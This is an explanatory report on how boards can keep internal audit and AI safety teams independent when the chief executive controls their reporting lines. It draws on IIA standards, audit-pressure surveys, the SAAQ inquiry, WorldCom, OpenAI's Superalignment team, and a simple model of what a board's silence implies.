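# Keeping internal audit and safety teams independent when the chief executive controls reporting lines

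## Boards, chief executives and the functions that check them

Large organisations employ people to check on their own management. Internal auditors examine whether a company's controls work. In industries whose products can hurt people, safety teams test the products and argue for delay when the tests go badly. At the companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, safety teams look for dangerous abilities in a new model, like helping people make biological weapons or break into computer networks, and judge whether the safeguards are strong enough to continue training or release the model. All of these people work for the company they check. The value of their findings depends a good deal on who hires them, sets their pay and reads their reports, and problems arise when the chief executive does all three.

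### What a board can see

A board of directors sits at the top of a company. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), which sets the auditing profession's standards, says the board should decide how much risk the company may take and oversee how managers handle it. The board delegates running the business to management and provides the money and staff to do it. The chief executive is the most senior manager and answers to the board, which can replace them. In some countries the chief executive also sits on the board and may chair it.

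Directors without a management job serve part-time. In the Internal Audit Foundation's *2026 North American Pulse of Internal Audit* (2026), a survey of about 370 heads of internal audit, 48% said their board's audit committee (the group of directors who deal with auditors) had met four times or fewer in the past year. Directors who meet so rarely cannot find out for themselves what happens in the company. They rely on what the executives tell them, as Schuett (2024) points out in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, and executives may tell a board what they think it wants to hear. The chief executive is typically the main channel between the executives and the board.

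Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which one party (the principal) depends on another (the agent) to act on its behalf but cannot fully see what the agent does. Here the board is the principal, because it is legally responsible for overseeing risk. The executives are the agents, who run the risky activities and know most about them.

Suppose the board of an AI developer hears that a new model has passed its safety tests. The directors do not know which tests the company ran, who chose them, or whether a worrying result in the first week went away because somebody fixed the model or because somebody changed the test. The executives know, or can quickly find out, but they may also have promised customers a launch date. Even if nobody lies, a summary that omits these details can mislead the board.

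AI developers have given their boards formal roles in safety decisions, which makes the independence of internal audit and safety teams more important. Under the 2023 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's published rules linking a model's capabilities to required safeguards, the board could overrule senior management. Anthropic's board had to approve changes to that company's equivalent, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Schuett concludes that directors with such powers need information that does not come only from the people they might overrule.

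### Internal audit, independence and objectivity

One long-established answer is internal audit: a team inside the company that checks whether its risk management and controls work, and reports what it finds to the board. In practice "the board" often means the audit committee, as the IIA's *Chief Audit Executive's Guide to Domain III* (2024) explains. (A chief audit executive is the head of internal audit.)

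People who work on AI often use "internal audit" more loosely, for any audit that a company carries out on itself. Schuett separates the two senses, and the distinction is worth keeping because an audit in the loose sense can leave the board no better informed. For example, an engineer might check her own division's model against a list of requirements and give the result only to the head of that division.

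Auditors produce assurance, which is an evidence-backed statement about whether a control works. "Nobody outside the security team can copy the model's weights" is only a claim until someone tests it. (The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model.) If an auditor tries to copy them from an ordinary engineer's account, fails, and shows the board the logs, the board has assurance about at least that one route. A head of risk tells the board how large the risks are, while the head of internal audit tells it how far to trust that estimate. In Schuett's example, the head of internal audit tells the board that the method behind the estimate is flawed.

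Internal audit is worth having only if it meets two separate requirements: the function must be organisationally independent, and the individual auditor must be objective.

Organisational independence is a function's freedom from interference by the people whose work it checks. The IIA's *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024) list warning signs: the head of internal audit has no direct contact with the board, or managers try to narrow the agreed scope of the work, hold back data, press auditors to change their findings, or cut the budget until the function cannot do its job.

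Objectivity is an individual's unbiased state of mind. Auditors may lose it when they review their own past work, or an area they know so well that they have stopped asking questions. Pay can also bias them, for instance when an auditor's bonus depends mainly on the opinion of the managers under review. The IIA also warns against rewarding auditors by the number of problems they find, which biases them toward reporting too many.

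Two invented cases show how independence and objectivity can fail separately. In the first, a developer's internal audit team reports to the board, has its own budget and can open any file. It sends an auditor to examine how the company tests models for hacking ability, a programme she ran until six months ago. Nobody pressures her, but she finds the programme sensible because she built it. Her objectivity has failed even though the audit function is independent. Under the IIA's rules, an auditor's objectivity counts as impaired whenever she gives assurance on something she was responsible for in the previous 12 months.

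In the second case, an evaluator with no stake in a release tests a safeguard carefully and concludes that it fails too often. His team reports to the executive in charge of the launch, who leaves the finding out of the board's summary. The evaluator was objective, but his team was not independent. Replacing him would not help, because the executive could still withhold the finding. A direct line to the board would address this problem, though it would not have helped the first company, which needed a different auditor.

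### The three lines model

Companies commonly divide this work using the three lines model, which sorts everyone who deals with risk by role. The current version comes from a position paper by the IIA (2020), which the institute revised in September 2024 to match the glossary of its new standards. Most listed companies have adopted the model, according to Schuett, and it is especially popular in finance.

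- **First line:** the people who make and deliver the product. They also remain responsible for managing its risks.
- **Second line:** specialists who help with those risks, monitor them, and challenge the people in the first line.
- **Third line:** internal audit, which gives assurance to the board and to management and stays out of management's decisions.

Outside auditors and regulators can add assurance. The IIA stresses that the three lines are roles, which need not match departments, and that they operate at the same time.

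At an AI developer, the researchers and engineers who train a model and the product teams who release it are the first line. Evaluation and safety teams are the second line when they test for dangerous capabilities, set the thresholds in the safety framework, and challenge the first line about bad results. Internal audit is the third line. It would check whether the tests covered everything the safety framework requires, whether any results were missing, and whether the summary given to the board matched the underlying records. It would not normally repeat the tests themselves, such as those of a model's hacking ability.

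Real teams fit the three lines model less neatly. Schuett notes that the people who build an AI model often evaluate it themselves during training, and that a separate team may run another set of evaluations before release, using prompts the builders have not seen. The builders' tests are useful engineering, but they amount to the first line checking itself. Schuett worries that people with strong reasons to ship quickly will play down alarming results, knowingly or not. The separate team comes much closer to providing challenge in the three lines model's sense.

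Safety teams raise a harder problem, because many kinds of safety work consist of building things. For example, one team might train a filter to block requests for help with dangerous pathogens, decide how often the filter may fail, and then write the assessment that it is good enough for release. Building the filter is first-line work, because the filter is part of the product and of how the company manages the product's risks, while judging it is second-line work, which is meant to challenge the first line. The team would therefore have to challenge its own work. If it reported that the filter was inadequate, it would be reporting its own failure and probably delaying a launch.

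The IIA permits this arrangement, since its model allows a team, or even one person, to hold first-line and second-line roles together. A decent argument for it is that those who built the filter know best where it is weak, and a developer may employ only a handful of people who understand the problem. But it creates the same bias as when the auditor reviewed her own testing programme, and the 12-month rule doesn't apply because the IIA's standards bind internal auditors, not safety teams. A developer that wants real challenge has to deliberately give the verdict on each safeguard to people who did not build it.

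Such overlaps also occur outside AI developers. In the Internal Audit Foundation's survey, 86% of heads of internal audit had some responsibility beyond auditing, and 34% were responsible for company-wide risk management, which is second-line work. According to the IIA, internal audit is not independent of an area that its head helps to run, so the board should get its assurance about that area from a qualified third party.

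Even a safety team that builds nothing remains part of management. The IIA says second-line roles are "never fully independent from management", whatever their reporting lines, because their advice feeds directly into management's decisions. It accepts that the heads of second-line functions may report straight to the board, and notes that the law requires such arrangements at some regulated financial institutions. A direct line to the board gives a safety team some protection from the executives it challenges, but does not make it as independent as internal audit.

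*The new three lines model for structuring corporate governance* traces the 2020 revision of the model to a growing number of unsettled questions about how to apply the older version, the "three lines of defence". Critics also complained that the older version treated risk only as a threat. The IIA (2020) accepted this point when it announced the change, saying that decisions about risk are as much about seizing opportunities as about defence.

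### Two reporting lines, and who holds them

"Who do you report to?" has two answers for a head of internal audit, and it can have two for a head of safety. The functional reporting line runs to whoever controls the substance of the work. The administrative reporting line runs to whoever handles day-to-day matters. The decisions divide up roughly like this:

| Functional line | Administrative line |
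|---|---|
| Approving the function's mandate | Approving expenses |
| Approving its plan of work and its budget | Providing office space and equipment |
| Appointing and dismissing its head | Handling leave and other staff procedures |
| Evaluating and paying its head | Applying general company policies |
| Receiving its findings | Passing on routine communications |

Responsibility is least settled for the head of internal audit's pay. The Internal Audit Foundation counts pay as part of functional reporting to the board, whereas under the IIA's standards the board need only give senior management its input.

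Internal auditors normally have two bosses. In the Foundation's survey, 85% said they reported functionally to a board, an audit committee or something similar. For administrative matters, 38% reported to the chief financial officer and 35% to the chief executive or, in the public sector, an equivalent or political body. These self-reported figures are a guide to ordinary corporate practice in North America, but they provide little evidence about AI developers because only about 2% of respondents worked in the information industry.

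A chief executive can approve an auditor's travel expenses without threatening the auditor's independence. The IIA recommends that the head of internal audit report administratively to the chief executive, because this gives the head of internal audit the standing to challenge other executives. But it sees a danger in auditing one's administrative superior. For example, it says independence may be impaired if the head of internal audit reports to the chief financial officer and also audits the treasury, which the chief financial officer runs. The IIA limits this example to executives other than the chief executive.

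The exception probably exists because every department ultimately answers to the chief executive, so without it internal audit would have no place in the organisation chart. It is tolerable as long as internal audit reports functionally to the board, because the chief executive then handles administration while the board decides what the auditors examine and whether their head keeps the job.

If both reporting lines run to the chief executive, that safeguard is gone. Suppose the chief executive of an AI developer decides to release a model before the second round of safety tests has finished. This is the kind of decision that most needs checking, but the chief executive approves the audit plan and can leave release decisions off it. The chief executive also sets the budget, reads the findings before the directors do, and can dismiss the person who wrote them. Even if the chief executive never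 uses these powers, knowing that they exist may affect what the head of internal audit includes in next year's plan.

This arrangement would clearly depart from professional standards for internal audit, but it is the default for a safety team. The team belongs to management, which answers to the chief executive, so the chief executive holds both reporting lines unless the board has deliberately taken over some of the decisions in the left-hand column. Until it does, the directors learn about the chief executive's riskiest choices from people whose jobs the chief executive controls.

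## How a chief executive's control weakens audit and safety work

Several decisions determine whether a finding reaches the directors, and a chief executive who controls both the audit and safety reporting lines can influence all of them. In a hypothetical case, an AI developer's safety framework requires evaluators to test each finished model for hacking ability before release. An internal auditor suspects that they tested the newest model three weeks too early, before a final round of training that improved its coding. If she is right, nobody knows how well the finished model can break into computers. The launch is ten days away, and the chief executive has already announced the date.

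### From discovery to the boardroom

The auditor can examine release testing only if the audit plan, which the chief executive approves, covers it. No plan covers everything, so outsiders will struggle to tell a deliberate omission from ordinary priority-setting. The chief executive can also ask for advice instead of an audit. Mélanie Roussy, an accounting professor, points out in *L'audit interne* (2025), her brief to a public inquiry in Quebec, that auditors don't automatically report their advisory work to the audit committee. If the chief executive invites the auditor to "help the evaluations team improve its process", the auditor may find the same mistake an audit would have found and tell only that team's manager.

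A reviewer who needs test logs must get them from people who answer to the chief executive, and they can refuse, stall or send a summary. Quebec's Commission Gallant heard an account of similar obstruction at the province's public car insurer, the Société de l'assurance automobile du Québec (SAAQ). The inquiry examined how the SAAQ had replaced its computer systems through a programme called CASA, and how much the people in authority had known about the programme's problems. Poirier (2025), a former SAAQ internal auditor, wrote in *Ajout d'information sur ma déclaration* that project staff moved risk meetings or "forgot" to invite the auditors. When the project team realised that the auditors were using a software tool to cross-check its progress, he wrote, it moved the work to a place they could not open. He also wrote that the auditors began joining online meetings five or ten minutes late,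 because managers cut a meeting short once they noticed an auditor in it. His account is an untested recollection written years afterwards, but the audit team also complained in its March 2022 report that it had difficulty getting the information it needed.

Suppose the auditor gets the logs and is right about the test. Someone must still decide how serious the finding is, and at many companies only the most serious findings go to the board. The head of evaluations may honestly argue that the last round of training changed little, so the old test result is still a fair guide, and a chief executive who wants a lower severity rating only has to agree with him.

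Demanding more proof has much the same effect. According to Poirier, the SAAQ's auditors could escalate a problem only with irrefutable evidence that someone new to the subject would understand, which ruled out most technical faults. Few findings about hacking tests would meet that standard. He also described a rule that the auditors had to keep a problem from the board if the technology division fixed it in time. Under that rule, the evaluators in the invented case could rerun the test over a weekend, and if the model passed, the directors would never learn that the company had nearly released an untested model or that only an auditor had noticed.

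Executives have a good reason to read a draft audit report, because auditors make mistakes, but checking the facts can turn into approving the report. For example, on 2 March 2022 the SAAQ's head of internal audit emailed his report on CASA to the vice-president whose teams ran the programme and asked for a "final validation" (Pelletier and Malenfant, 2022). He had agreed this step with the chief executive. The report warned that the schedule had little or no slack and that the project's risk analysis did not cover whether the new system was feasible.

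The vice-president, Malenfant, replied the next evening and copied the chief executive. In *Réponse au courriel "Rapport DVIEP CASA"* (2022), he objected that none of his six project leaders had been asked to check the report and that he could not validate it in 24 hours. He said it contradicted what his teams had been telling him. He returned the slides with every passage that surprised or worried him marked in yellow, and remarked that the two auditors were new to their profession and had never carried out a programme of this size. Some of this may have been fair. If the project leaders really had not seen the report, it could have contained errors they would have caught.

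The following morning the head of audit wrote that he would postpone filing the report. A note for the committee meeting scheduled for 10 March still included the main warnings, such as the lack of a fallback plan, and recommended hiring an independent firm to examine the project. The emails show that an executive under review could delay a report, but not that he suppressed it. The note was milder than the draft in places. For example, the draft called the slack in the schedule very thin or even non-existent, and the note left out "or even non-existent". This difference proves little, because the note was a short summary and its author may have written it before the vice-president complained.

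But delay can be enough, as in the invented case, where a two-week postponement would bring the finding to the board after the launch. An executive can also speak to the directors first. Miller, an audit consultant who wrote *The Politics of Internal Auditing* (2015) with the accounting professor Larry Rittenberg, describes one who gave the chief executive and the board his version of events before the head of audit could present theirs, and so swayed the conclusion.

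Even a finding that reaches the board on time may change nothing, because internal auditors can only make recommendations. As Roussy explains, the managers responsible for the problem draw up the plan to fix it, and the chief executive approves that plan. Unless the directors demand an answer by a set date, the company can launch the model while management is still considering the finding. Miller gives a more extreme example, in which a chief executive refused to meet the head of audit because the company's lawyer had advised against having direct knowledge of the problem.

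The SAAQ later said in its response to the province's auditor general, *Rapport de la Vérificatrice générale du Québec* (2025), that it should have postponed the project's launch. After the inquiry reported, it apologised and said that senior management had failed to inform elected officials and the public adequately, according to CTV News' *SAAQ apologizes, pledges to regain trust after Gallant report*. That admission concerns politicians and the public, so it does not show how much the auditors' warnings were weakened before they reached the board.

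### Interference and anticipation

In most of these examples, an executive withholds a file, marks up a draft or threatens a career, which usually leaves a witness or an email. It is harder to detect when staff soften their own work because they anticipate how an executive will react. For example, an auditor knows who sets her bonus and who will decide whether she gets a larger team. Without being asked, she leaves release testing out of next year's plan, or writes "opportunity for improvement" where she would once have written "failure".

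Roussy quotes a phrase from research on Canadian public-sector auditors that describes part of this, "knowing what not to know". An auditor who senses that a subject is politically sensitive chooses her audits, questions and document requests so that she never comes across the awkward fact, and she can then truthfully say that she suppressed nothing. She may do this without realising it.

A ban on executives altering audit reports would stop some interference, but it would do little to stop staff from adjusting their work to what they expect the chief executive wants. This can happen even when she sincerely asks for bad news, because her staff know she controls their pay.

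Poirier wrote that no manager ever threatened the auditors directly and that the warnings always came through other people. One colleague laughed as he told Poirier to check his tyres before leaving work, but added that it was still a warning and that government computing in Quebec was a small world.

The best evidence on anticipation comes from *Internal auditors' roles* (Roussy, 2013), which draws on 42 long interviews with experienced internal auditors in Quebec's public administration. The auditors described two main roles, protecting the top manager and helping the organisation. Protection included acting as a shield and keeping secrets. The auditors thought they should put the top manager ahead of audit committee members. They still regarded themselves as independent, in a limited sense that Roussy calls "grey independence".

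These auditors were describing how they saw their job, not complaining about pressure. A chief executive has little need to pressure an auditor who already sees the job that way. Forty-two interviews in one province's public sector cannot show how common this attitude is, least of all at a technology company, but they do show that professional auditors can hold it openly. Roussy and Rodrigue (2018), in *Internal Audit*, went on to interview heads of audit and experienced auditors about a related habit, the techniques that heads use in their annual report to the audit committee to manage its impression of them.

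In her brief to the inquiry, Roussy argues that chief executives usually deserve the board's trust, though not blind trust, and that they also need internal audit because they cannot see everything in their own organisation. She reports a saying among auditors that the chief executive is either their best ally or their worst enemy, and warns that open suspicion would itself restrict the auditors' work. Her view seems right but incomplete. A supportive chief executive can help auditors get access every day, which a committee that meets four times a year cannot do. But if access depends on that support, the auditors can lose access just when they find something the chief executive dislikes. Schuett lists such capture by senior management among the main limits of internal audit at AI developers.

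### What silence tells the board

In most months a board hears of no serious failure. This should reassure the directors only to the extent that they would have heard of a failure if one had happened, and a small calculation shows how much that matters.

Suppose a company has a 20% chance of having a serious control failure. Internal audit detects 80% of such failures and never raises a false alarm. Each detected failure reaches the board with probability *r*. Among 1,000 such companies, 200 have a failure, and the auditors detect 160 of these and miss 40.

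If every detected failure reaches the board (*r* = 1), 160 boards hear bad news and 840 hear nothing. Of those 840, 40 have a failure, which is 4.8%. If only half the detected failures reach the board, 80 boards hear bad news and 920 hear nothing. Those 920 include the 40 with failures that the auditors missed and 80 with failures that someone kept from the board.

| Chance that a detected failure reaches the board (*r*) | Boards that hear nothing | Of these, boards with a failure | Chance of a failure after silence |
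|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 840 | 40 | 4.8% |
| 0.5 | 920 | 120 | 13.0% |
| 0 | 1,000 | 200 | 20.0% |

The general formula follows from the same reasoning. Let *p* be the chance that a failure exists and *d* the chance that audit detects it. The board hears something only if there is a failure, audit detects it and the report gets through, which has probability *pdr*. It therefore hears nothing with probability 1 − *pdr*. The chance that a failure exists and the board does not hear of it is *p*(1 − *dr*). Dividing the second probability by the first gives:

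P(failure, given silence) = *p*(1 − *dr*) / (1 − *pdr*)

When *r* is 0, the formula reduces to *p*, so the board is exactly as well informed as if it had no auditors, though it may feel better informed. Roussy warns of an "illusion of control", in which people trust an organisation more because it has an internal audit function, whatever its quality.

Better auditors do not help much if their findings do not get through. When only half of findings get through (*r* = 0.5), raising detection from 80% to 100% lowers the chance of a hidden failure only from 13.0% to 11.1%. Keeping detection at 80% and letting every finding through lowers it from 13.0% to 4.8%.

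Nervous auditors who avoid sensitive areas can do as much damage as executives who suppress reports, because *d* and *r* enter the formula only as a product. If nobody blocks a report but auditors detect only 40% of failures because of this avoidance, the chance that a failure exists when the board hears nothing is 13.0%, the same as when executives stop half of the reports. A board that makes sure it receives every report therefore still has to deal with auditors avoiding sensitive areas.

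The directors also do not know *r*. If they think it equally likely that everything or nothing gets through, they should again put the chance of a failure at 13.0% after one silent period. If they assume that everything gets through, they will put it at 4.8%.

Auditors sometimes raise false alarms, and an executive who corrects a mistaken finding before it reaches the directors helps them. Serious findings are probably less likely than minor ones to reach the board, because nobody gains much by hiding something like a late expense report. A board that receives a steady stream of minor findings may therefore conclude that its auditors speak freely, even though findings that could stop a launch have little chance of reaching it.

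### How common is the pressure?

Rittenberg and Miller's *The Politics of Internal Auditing* draws on 23 interviews, a focus group and a quick survey of heads of internal audit in North America. The survey had 494 respondents, according to the Journal of Accountancy. Accounting Today's *Corporate Pressure Threatens Objectivity of Internal Auditors* reports that 54.7% said they had been told at least once to omit or modify an important finding, and 49.0% said they had been told not to audit a high-risk area. 31.5% said they had been told to work in a low-risk area so that an executive could investigate or retaliate against somebody else. The pressure also included cuts to staff and budgets and, as the Wisconsin School of Business' *Internal Auditors Face Intense Political Pressures to Influence Findings* (2015) reports, physical threats.

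A much larger survey found lower figures. Between February and April 2015 the IIA's research foundation surveyed 14,518 internal auditors in 166 countries, and Rittenberg analysed their answers on this subject in *Ethics and Pressure*. Among the roughly 10,000 who answered the main question, 23% said that at some point in their careers someone had directed them to suppress or significantly modify a valid finding. Another 65% said this had never happened, and 11% preferred not to answer. Among heads of audit, 29% said they had been given such a direction.

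Both surveys find that pressure is common, and Rittenberg says that the second corroborates the first. But the figure for heads of audit in the first is nearly twice that in the second. The surveys cover different populations, and the wording of the first, "omit or modify an important finding", includes more than that of the second, "suppress or significantly modify a valid" one. People who have faced pressure may also be more likely to answer a quick survey about office politics. The lower figure, from the broader survey, is the safer guide to how often heads of audit face this kind of pressure.

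In the larger survey, 38% of the heads of audit who had experienced this pressure said it came from the chief executive, more than named any other source. Operations managers came next at 25%, then the chief financial officer at 24%. But 12% named the board and 6% the audit committee, so a reporting line to the directors does not remove every source of pressure.

Junior auditors gave a different answer. Of those who had felt pressure, 44% said it came from their own department. Rittenberg suggests that inexperienced staff may raise trivial points or write them up badly, and that their bosses correct them. Alternatively, heads of audit may soften findings in advance because they know what the chief executive will accept. The two would look much alike to a junior auditor, and the survey data can't distinguish between them.

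When auditors refused to back down, the most common penalty was exclusion from meetings, which 33% reported. Only 1% reported pay cuts, and 1% reported demotions. Exclusion is more serious than it may sound, because auditors who are kept out of meetings will miss some later problems.

No one can calculate a value of *r* from these surveys. The main question covered a whole career, so a "yes" might mean one incident in twenty years or one a month. It did not show whether the auditor gave in. No one checked whether the auditor's finding was correct, and Rittenberg notes that some pressure is just disagreement about the facts. He adds the 11% who declined to answer to the 23% who said "yes" because he thinks their silence may reflect intimidation, but some may have skipped the question for other reasons.

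Self-reports are worst at detecting auditors who avoid unwelcome findings before anyone pressures them. An auditor who never writes anything unwelcome will never be ordered to delete it, so she can honestly tick "never". A company where everyone has learned what not to find could look excellent in such a survey. The surveys also don't show that reporting to the chief executive caused the pressure, since companies with weak boards may differ in many other ways. Experiments that vary the reporting line are better suited to testing that. The figures are also old, though researchers have continued to use them. *Internal audit quality and resistance to pressure*, a later study of whether better audit functions help their heads resist pressure, relies on data from 2015.

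### Resources and priorities at OpenAI

The evidence about safety teams at AI developers comes mostly from what people said when they left. The best-known statement came in May 2024 from Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's Superalignment team with company co-founder Ilya Sutskever. The team worked on preventing long-term disasters from advanced AI. Both men left in the same week.

Leike then wrote publicly that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months, as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit*. He said the team was sometimes "struggling for compute", the computing power needed for AI research, and that crucial research was getting harder to do. He also said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the company should spend much more of its effort preparing for the next generations of models.

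Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Greg Brockman, the president, replied that weekend that OpenAI had to keep improving its safety work to match the stakes of each new model. They said they did not yet know when they would reach their safety bar for releases, and that it was fine if this delayed releases. In the passages Axios quotes, they do not say how much computing power the team had asked for or received. OpenAI disbanded the team and said it was redistributing the work across the company.

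Leike was in a position to know, but he gave no figures, and he was not a neutral judge of how much computing power his team should have because he wanted more. He did not accuse anyone of altering a finding or hiding one from the board. Axios wrote that the departures might point to a wider split inside OpenAI but were at least as likely to be the last dissent over the company's strategy of moving fast.

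His complaint still matters for safety teams' independence, because a team cannot report the results of experiments it could not run. In the calculation above, a shortage of computing power lowers *d*, the chance of detecting a problem, without anyone altering a report. The shortage is also easy to defend, since every team at an AI developer wants more computing power and someone has to turn most of them down. Directors who want to know whether safety work is losing out would need to see what the team requested, what it received and which experiments it dropped.

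Disbanding a safety team makes it harder for the board to oversee safety work. Spreading the researchers across the company may have benefits, such as putting them closer to the people who build the models. But their requests for computing power are then hidden in other departments' budgets, and no single leader can tell the board that the work as a whole is falling behind.

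## Choosing who appoints, directs, pays and dismisses the head of audit or safety

A company can truthfully say that its head of audit "reports to the board" while the chief executive makes most of the decisions about that person's job. The functional reporting line covers at least seven decisions (mandate, appointment, pay, plan of work, budget, appraisal and dismissal), and a company can assign each to a different person or body.

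The usual candidates to oversee the head of audit or safety are the chief financial officer, the general counsel (the company's top lawyer), the chief executive and a committee of the board. The finance chief is a poor choice to oversee internal audit in anything beyond administration, because auditors spend much of their time checking accounts and financial controls that the finance department is responsible for. The conflict of interest is smaller for a safety team, since the finance chief doesn't train or test models. But some conflict remains, because launches bring in revenue and the finance chief has to explain any delay to investors.

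A general counsel owes a professional duty to the company, not to the chief executive personally. But the general counsel also has to defend the company in court, and so has reason to prefer that damaging findings go unwritten or stay under legal privilege, which limits who may read them. For example, a written finding that a filter fails one time in twenty is useful to engineers, but also to anyone suing the company.

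The chief executive sees more of the company than anyone else but also has the greatest conflict of interest. Members of a board committee have less personally at stake in a particular launch, though they know the least about it.

### The seven decisions

The IIA's current standards took effect in January 2025. The IIA has no power over boards, so it places the formal requirements on the head of internal audit and lists what the board and senior management should do as "essential conditions". The IIA divides the seven decisions as follows:

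| Decision | The board | Senior management |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Approves the charter that records it | Gives its views; supports the mandate across the company |
| Appointment | Authorises it; approves the role and identifies the qualifications needed | Gives input; handles the hiring process |
| Pay | Gives input | Decides, after asking for the board's input |
| Plan of work | Approves it | Explains its view of strategy and risks |
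| Budget | Approves it, along with the staffing and other resources | May handle the administrative side |
| Appraisal | Gives input | Decides, after asking for the board's input |
| Dismissal | Authorises it | Gives input |

The board should have the head of audit report to it directly and require that the position be senior enough for its holder to work without interference. Senior management should recognise this reporting relationship. At least once a year, the head of audit must confirm to the board that the audit function is independent, and must report any incident that may have impaired its independence.

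The head of audit, the board and senior management may agree that one of these conditions is unnecessary, as long as the head of audit documents the reasons and what will compensate for its absence. An AI developer could therefore claim to follow the standards while its chief executive alone decides whether to dismiss the head of audit. A head of audit who disagrees can conclude that the function does not conform and make that record available to an outside assessor, but must raise the dispute with their own job at risk.

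**Mandate.** A finance chief writing the mandate would probably centre it on financial controls, and a general counsel would probably centre it on legal compliance. A chief executive might write a broad mandate that excludes their own decisions. The IIA allows a charter to restrict internal audit to some divisions, so a developer could exclude model training and release without breaking its standards. The committee should therefore check what the charter leaves out. For a safety team, it should also check that the mandate names the decisions that require the team's assessment.

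**Appointment.** A board has much less control if it only approves the head of audit than if it chooses one. If the chief executive presents a single finalist a week before the post falls vacant, the directors can hardly refuse without leaving it empty. The IIA suggests that directors review candidates' CVs and take part in interviews before anyone is selected. It also says that the board should appoint an interim head whenever the post is empty. Otherwise a chief executive could fill the post for a year with an acting head who hopes to get the permanent job.

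Directors may struggle to judge whether a candidate understands model evaluations, and the finance chief and general counsel are unlikely to be much better at it. The chief executive or chief scientist can judge this, so excluding them from the selection would be a mistake. An outside expert could also advise the committee.

**Pay.** The IIA has reduced the board's role in setting the head of audit's pay. The 2017 edition of its standards listed approving that pay as an example of functional reporting to the board, whereas the 2024 edition asks the board only for input. American bank supervisors are stricter. Under guidelines that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) adopted in 2014 for large national banks, the audit committee approves the head of audit's appointment, removal and annual pay. The board or its risk committee has the same powers over the head of risk, and no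 executive in charge of a business unit may oversee either function. The guidelines originally covered banks with at least $50 billion in assets, and in December 2025 the OCC proposed raising that threshold to $700 billion.

The OCC's rule is the better model for an AI developer, because whoever sets the pay can reward the head of audit or safety for raising few problems without giving an order or putting anything in writing. Committee approval will not remove every bias. If a head of safety holds a large amount of company stock, a successful launch may be worth more to her than several years' salary, even if the committee approved the grant. The committee can at least avoid tying her bonus to launch dates or revenue.

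The finance chief has the most reason to keep accounting out of the audit plan, the general counsel to keep out legal disputes, and the chief executive to keep out his or her own decisions. All three also know things that should shape the plan, so the IIA has management explain its view of the risks before the board approves the plan. If the head of audit and an executive disagree about scope, the head of audit must give the board the facts so that the directors can decide whether to intervene.

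The committee needs to see the budget that the audit or safety team requested as well as the one management recommends, because too small a budget limits what auditors can cover. The finance chief should compare requests across departments, since he or she can do this better than any director, but the committee should make the final decision and approve any later cuts. A safety team's budget should include computing power and time with the engineers who trained the model, as well as money.

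**Appraisal.** A committee that meets four times a year sees little of how the head of audit runs the team. Executives see more, but some of them have recently received bad audit reports, which may bias their opinions. The committee would do better to collect those opinions and write the appraisal itself. If management writes it and the directors then approve a pay rise based on it, management has largely decided the rise.

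**Dismissal.** The Basel Committee, where bank supervisors from around the world agree common standards, goes further than the IIA. Under its 2015 governance principles, the board or its risk committee should approve the removal of a head of risk, and the bank should disclose the removal publicly and discuss the reasons with its supervisor. An AI developer has no equivalent supervisor, but it could still commit to disclosing such removals, which would make it harder for a chief executive to describe a dismissal as an ordinary departure.

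A rule about dismissal also needs to cover reorganisation. A chief executive who may not dismiss the head of safety could still transfer her staff, narrow her mandate or dissolve her team. OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team after the team's leaders left. The committee should have to approve any change that would remove most of the head's staff or authority.

### WorldCom

WorldCom, an American telephone company, shows how a finance chief can narrow internal auditors' work, and how much a reporting line to the board can still achieve. Its internal auditors formally reported to the audit committee, but in most respects they answered to Scott Sullivan, the chief financial officer, according to the investigation the board commissioned after the company's collapse. They mostly looked for savings in the company's operations and left the accounts to the outside auditor, Arthur Andersen.

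WorldCom's largest expense was the fees it paid other networks to carry its calls. Starting in 2001, Sullivan's staff recorded part of these fees as investment in equipment, which let the company spread the cost over many years and report higher profits immediately. They moved about $3.8 billion this way over five quarters.

Cynthia Cooper, the head of internal audit, first came across a different problem. In March 2002 the head of the wireless business complained to her that Sullivan was raising profits with about $400 million set aside for customers' unpaid bills. Cooper took the matter to the audit committee, chaired by Max Bobbitt, and Sullivan backed down. The Wall Street Journal reported in October 2002 that Sullivan then phoned Cooper and warned her not to interfere in that business again.

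Cooper instead widened her team's work to include the accounts. In May one of her managers, Glyn Smith, received a newspaper article about a former employee who said he had lost his job after questioning how the company recorded its capital spending, so the team began there. Finance staff described some very large transfers as "prepaid capacity" but could not explain the term. Another auditor, Gene Morse, got wide access to the accounting system through a colleague in information technology. He searched it largely at night, when heavy use was less likely to be noticed, and found entries worth hundreds of millions of dollars with no supporting documents.

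On 11 June Sullivan asked Cooper to postpone the audit until later in the year. She refused, and she and Smith contacted Bobbitt, who put them in touch with KPMG, which had just replaced Andersen. On 17 June the auditors asked the accounting managers for evidence supporting the entries. The managers had none, and the controller, who ran the accounting department, admitted he could not justify them. The audit committee met on 20 June and gave Sullivan a few days to defend himself. By 25 June WorldCom had dismissed him and announced the false entries, and in July it filed for bankruptcy.

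The line to the committee mattered because Cooper could contact its chair without Sullivan's permission. But her team found the entries only by going beyond its usual work and getting around the finance department's control of the data. Moving internal audit from the finance chief to the chief executive would have added little protection, because a jury later found Bernard Ebbers, chief executive until April 2002, guilty of fraud over the same accounts.

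WorldCom is famous partly because Cooper refused to wait. An auditor who agreed to wait might never have become a case study, so her success is weak evidence of how often this arrangement works.

### Experiments and correlations

The most direct experimental evidence comes from *Internal audit reporting lines, fraud risk decomposition, and assessments of fraud risk* (Norman, Rose and Rose, 2010), an experiment with 172 experienced internal auditors that varied the level of fraud risk and whether the auditor reported to management or to the audit committee. Contrary to expectation, the auditors gave lower fraud-risk ratings when they reported to the committee. Because the researchers assigned the reporting line, differences between companies cannot explain the result.

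The auditors saw more personal threat in reporting a high risk to the committee than in reporting it to management, and this led them to lower their ratings. One plausible reason is that a high rating given to an executive is a private warning, which the executive can act on and perhaps take credit for. The same rating given to the directors suggests that management has let the company become vulnerable, and the auditor still has to work with those managers. Norman and colleagues also see the committee itself as a source of threats, because directors may demand an investigation or ask why the auditor didn't notice the risk sooner.

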